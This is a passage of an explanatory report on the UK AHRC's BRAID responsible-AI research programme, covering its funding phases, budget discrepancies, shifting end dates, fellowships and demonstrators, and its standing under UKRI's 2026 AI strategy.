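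They thought the arrival of commercial products based on large language models in 2022 had reduced the business incentive for responsible AI, and that companies and governments had then retreated from earlier commitments. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter closed or cut responsible AI teams. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The same month, the UK and US governments declined to sign an international statement in Paris calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a narrower remit that left out unfair bias.

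Their own evidence is a little more mixed than this suggests. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta moved most of its specialists into the team building generative AI products, where they may have had less independence but were closer to the decisions. Public research funding also continued, including £117 million from UKRI in 2023 for 12 doctoral training centres in AI. The retreat looks clearest in public promises and specialist company teams, and much weaker in academic research.

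Tollon and Vallor found it paradoxical that companies and governments were abandoning these commitments just when they needed public trust for AI to spread. Later evidence makes that argument less convincing. In *AI adoption*, a law firm's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, Whittaker reported that responsible AI measures were growing but had not kept pace with adoption. Organisations have evidently not waited for those measures before adopting AI. The directors' 2023 argument holds up better, because the legitimacy of AI's power does not depend on its commercial success.

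## The second phase and the longer timetable, 2024 to 2026

On 6 February 2024, AHRC confirmed a further £7.6 million for a second phase of BRAID, nearly doubling the original budget of £8.5 million. According to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*, the money would extend the programme "to 2027 and 2028". It would pay for large demonstrators, more rounds of fellowships, and AI skills training for professionals, which AHRC wanted to develop with industry.

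BRAID's share, including £2 million for ten scoping projects, was about a tenth of the funding announced that day. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council was putting £80 million into nine AI research hubs and £9 million into partnerships with American researchers.

### Funding ahead of a spending review

In 2022, AHRC had told applicants that the programme might last longer than three years if a later spending review provided the money. The demonstrators were still not certain to go ahead in June 2023, when UKRI's *BRAID Scoping to Embed Responsible AI in Context* made them "subject to" its funding commitments. AHRC confirmed the second phase in February 2024, before the government launched the next spending review in July.

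UKRI does not appear to have explained where the £7.6 million came from. The best clue is in its 2024 call for demonstrators, *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*, which counted BRAID as part of more than £100 million of UKRI funding for responsible AI. The second phase was therefore probably funded from money that UKRI already had or expected to receive. Research councils also award grants that run past the end of a spending review, so the condition AHRC set in 2022 may have been less strict than it sounded.

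The uncertainty in 2023 is a little surprising, because AHRC had said a year earlier that it would hold a budget for around five demonstrators. But the director's grant (up to £3.5 million), the scoping projects (£2.2 million in UKRI's later figure) and the first 17 fellowships (£2.4 million) come to about £8.1 million. If all three came from the original £8.5 million, only £0.4 million remained, too little for one demonstrator of the size AHRC wanted by 2024. So the second phase probably paid for some work that AHRC had planned for the first.

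### The £15.9 million total

The two budgets add up to £16.1 million, but UKRI and the University of Edinburgh both give the total as £15.9 million, and neither explains the difference.

Rounding cannot explain the whole difference, because the lowest amounts that round to £8.5 million and £7.6 million are £8.45 million and £7.55 million, which add up to £16 million. Either part of the budget changed or the announced figures covered slightly different things. For example, the first phase may have cost £8.3 million if the director's grant was below its maximum.

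The gap is only about 1% of the programme. £15.9 million is the better figure to use because UKRI has repeated it in several calls and announcements since the second phase began. UKRI describes the amount as "planned funding", so the final cost could still differ.

### When BRAID ends

The end date has moved several times. BRAID's *Bridging Responsible AI Divides*, the programme's own events page, describes a six-year investment from 2022 to 2028, but other dates are in circulation:

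| Source | End date |
|---|---|
| AHRC's call, 2022 | Three years from the start, so about November 2025 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, May 2022 | 2026 |
| UKRI's announcement, February 2024 | "2027 and 2028" |
| BRAID's events page | 2028 |
| Institute for Design Informatics' project page | 30 November 2028 |
| UKRI's programme page, October 2026 | May 2029 |

The 2024 announcement also exists in two versions. Museums and Heritage, a trade publication, reported that the extension would run "to 2027/28", which would normally mean the financial year ending in March 2028. UKRI's "2027 and 2028" may be a clumsy rewording of this. Edinburgh College of Art's *BRAID* still describes a "three-year" programme, which is out of date.

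The directors' work and the projects don't have to end together, and some of the remaining confusion comes from assuming that they do. The demonstrators had to start on 1 February 2025 and last 36 months, so they should finish at the end of January 2028. The projects with American researchers were due to start in late 2025 and can last up to two years. Unless some projects overrun or AHRC makes more long awards, most of the funded research will be over by early 2028.

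The directors' grant probably ends on 30 November 2028. The Institute for Design Informatics lists that date beside Luger and other members of the team, on the same page as the grant's start date, which is six years and one month earlier. If so, the directors would have ten months after the demonstrators end to bring the results together.

A six-month extension of the directors' grant from November 2028 would explain the May 2029 end date, but UKRI does not appear to have announced one. UKRI still calls BRAID a "six-year" programme on the same page, although October 2022 to May 2029 is more than six and a half years. The label is probably left over from an earlier version.

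### What AHRC planned and what it funded

By October 2026, AHRC had funded more fellowships and fewer demonstrators than it planned in 2022. It had also funded two kinds of project that were not in the plan. The figures below come from UKRI's programme page, the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*, and UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*. The last amount is an estimate based on the limits in UKRI's *AHRC BRAID DOT*, the call for projects with American researchers.

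| | Planned in 2022 | Funded by October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | Around 20 | 25 | £2.4 million for the first 17 |
| Demonstrators | Around five | Three | £3.5 million |
| Scoping projects | None | Ten | £2 million or £2.2 million |
| UK-US projects | None | Seven | Up to £840,000 from AHRC |

The university announced the first 17 fellowships on 7 May 2024, at an average of about £141,000 each. BRAID and the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, also placed seven fellows in government and regulators. It is unclear whether the later total of 25 fellowships includes these seven. The academy describes BRAID's own fellowships as a separate scheme, which suggests that the seven are extra and the true total is 32. But the government has called the seven "BRAID fellows". If UKRI counts them too, BRAID's own scheme has produced 18 fellowships,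 slightly fewer than planned.

The published figure of £3.5 million for the three demonstrators is more than the call's rules allowed. UKRI limited the full economic cost of each project to £1.1 million, so three could cost at most £3.3 million. AHRC would usually pay 80% of that, or £2.64 million. Some costs qualified for full payment, but even paying every cost in full would not have brought the total to £3.5 million. The published figure may include money from partners, or AHRC may have relaxed the limit.

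The funding figures for the scoping projects are closer together. UKRI reported £2 million when it announced the projects and £2.2 million later, which could reflect rounding or a change after the awards. Both figures are below £2.5 million, the most that ten projects could have received.

AHRC would pay 80% of the cost of each UK-US project, up to £120,000 of a maximum £150,000. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government funder, would pay the US researchers separately. DevelopmentAid's *AHRC BRAID DOT* (2025), a copy of the funding notice, gives a larger total of £1,075,000 and a maximum award of £268,000. That maximum is roughly £150,000 plus the $150,000 available to an American team, so the total probably includes both countries' money.

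The UK-US call was also closer to ordinary academic research than the 2022 plan. Projects had to study AI's effects on public debate, sustainability or law, and could not develop new AI tools. Articles and books were acceptable outputs.

Together with the original director's grant, these awards total roughly £12.4 million. That leaves about £3.5 million for the directors' work after 2025, the later fellowships, the skills training and smaller items such as the seven artworks that BRAID commissioned for a 2025 exhibition in Edinburgh. The first three years of the directors' work alone had a budget of £3.5 million, so the second three must cost less.

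The skills training is the least visible part of the second phase. UKRI's programme page lists no separate scheme for it, though some fellowships cover the subject, including one on AI literacy at the BBC. The directors' team may also be doing unlisted work.

### How the demonstrators changed

Under the 2022 plan, AHRC would have paid for ethicists to join technical projects funded elsewhere. By June 2023, it instead imagined "much larger scale" demonstrators with partners and co-funding, according to AHRC's *BRAID* (2023), a record of questions from a webinar for applicants. These would be live projects in real settings, and could start from a problem that a company, public body or charity faced.

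Under the 2024 call, each demonstrator would test and evaluate a responsible AI tool or practice in a particular place, such as a museum, bank or classroom. At least 51% of the work had to fall within AHRC's subjects, and most of the core team had to come from the arts and humanities. The team also needed at least two partners from outside universities, who had to contribute in cash or in kind. AHRC set no minimum contribution, but teams had to commit to increasing the partners' contributions during the project.

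Arts and humanities researchers now lead the project and bring in the technical expertise they need, reversing the original arrangement. This lets them choose the question and design a proper test without first finding a willing technical team.

However, demonstrators have less access to large AI projects that would go ahead without them. An ethicist inside a £10 million engineering project might change a system that many people will use, whereas a demonstrator may produce a good tool that no large developer adopts. AHRC kept its aim of influencing "the earliest stages" of AI research and development, but the 2024 rules did not require a demonstrator to join a large AI project.

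Because the projects were larger, there were also fewer of them. Five demonstrators at the average published cost of the three would have cost about £5.8 million, more than the roughly £5 million AHRC originally had for all the fellowships and demonstrators together.

The timetable made it difficult for the scoping projects to inform the demonstrators as intended. The projects started on 1 February 2024 and lasted six months, but teams had to submit an expression of interest for a demonstrator by 16 May and a full application by 27 June, before the scoping work ended. AHRC allowed applications from teams with no earlier BRAID funding, and only one of the three demonstrators, at the University of Nottingham, has the same leader as a scoping project. The other two may still have used the published findings. The scoping call had asked for lasting benefits whether or not more funding followed,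 so the other nine scoping projects may have been worthwhile regardless.

### Fellows in government

The partnership with the British Academy took BRAID further into policymaking. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* lists seven researchers who would each spend 12 months working with a government department or regulator. Their hosts included the AI Security Institute, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators coordinate their work. The awards ranged from about £64,000 to £120,000 and totalled just under £640,000. AHRC shared the cost with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the academy does not give the split.

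The hosts helped to set the topics, which included AI and copyright, the auditing of algorithms, and how regulation affects whether businesses and consumers adopt AI. The interest in adoption is closer to AHRC's 2022 call than to the directors' 2023 essay. A researcher inside a department can reach policymakers much more easily than one who only publishes a paper. But a department that helps to choose the questions may avoid those that could embarrass it.

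BRAID agreed to co-fund another round for 2026 to 2027. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2026-27, Route B Policy-led Scope Summary* (2026) lists one post with the regulators' forum and another with the Department for Work and Pensions. The second fellow would study how to direct AI training to the places and groups that most need it, as part of the government's plan to train 10 million workers. Applications closed on 5 August 2026, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law, almost four years after BRAID began.

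### BRAID's position in late 2026

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, with £1.6 billion for AI over the four years from 2026 to 2030. "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of the strategy's six priorities. UKRI mentioned neither BRAID nor Responsible AI UK in the strategy, so BRAID's omission is weak evidence of its standing.

In its strategy, UKRI promised large investments in mathematics, computer science and engineering but did not mention the arts and humanities. The section on responsible AI does include "social measures" for deploying the technology, which could cover BRAID's work. UKRI also wanted to connect researchers, regulators and organisations adopting AI within single funding programmes. This could help a successor to BRAID, or lead to a larger scheme replacing it. UKRI left such decisions to a later delivery plan.

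*Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026), the government's press release about the strategy, did mention BRAID. It cited the fellows in departments and regulators as an example of what UKRI's investment in AI had already achieved, but it described the subjects they were working on and reported no results.

UKRI does not appear to have announced a cut to BRAID or any funding beyond the £15.9 million, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the whole programme. UKRI's *Building a responsible AI framework for the cultural sector* describes one fellowship, but UKRI funded that project and chose to highlight it, so its account is poor evidence about the other awards.

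AHRC should have better evidence of its own, because in 2022 it required the directors to help develop a logic model (a plan linking activities to expected results) as the basis for annual reports. The demonstrators have more than a year left, so it is too early to judge them. But AHRC could already evaluate the scoping projects, which ended in 2024, and the first fellowships, which lasted only 12 or 18 months.
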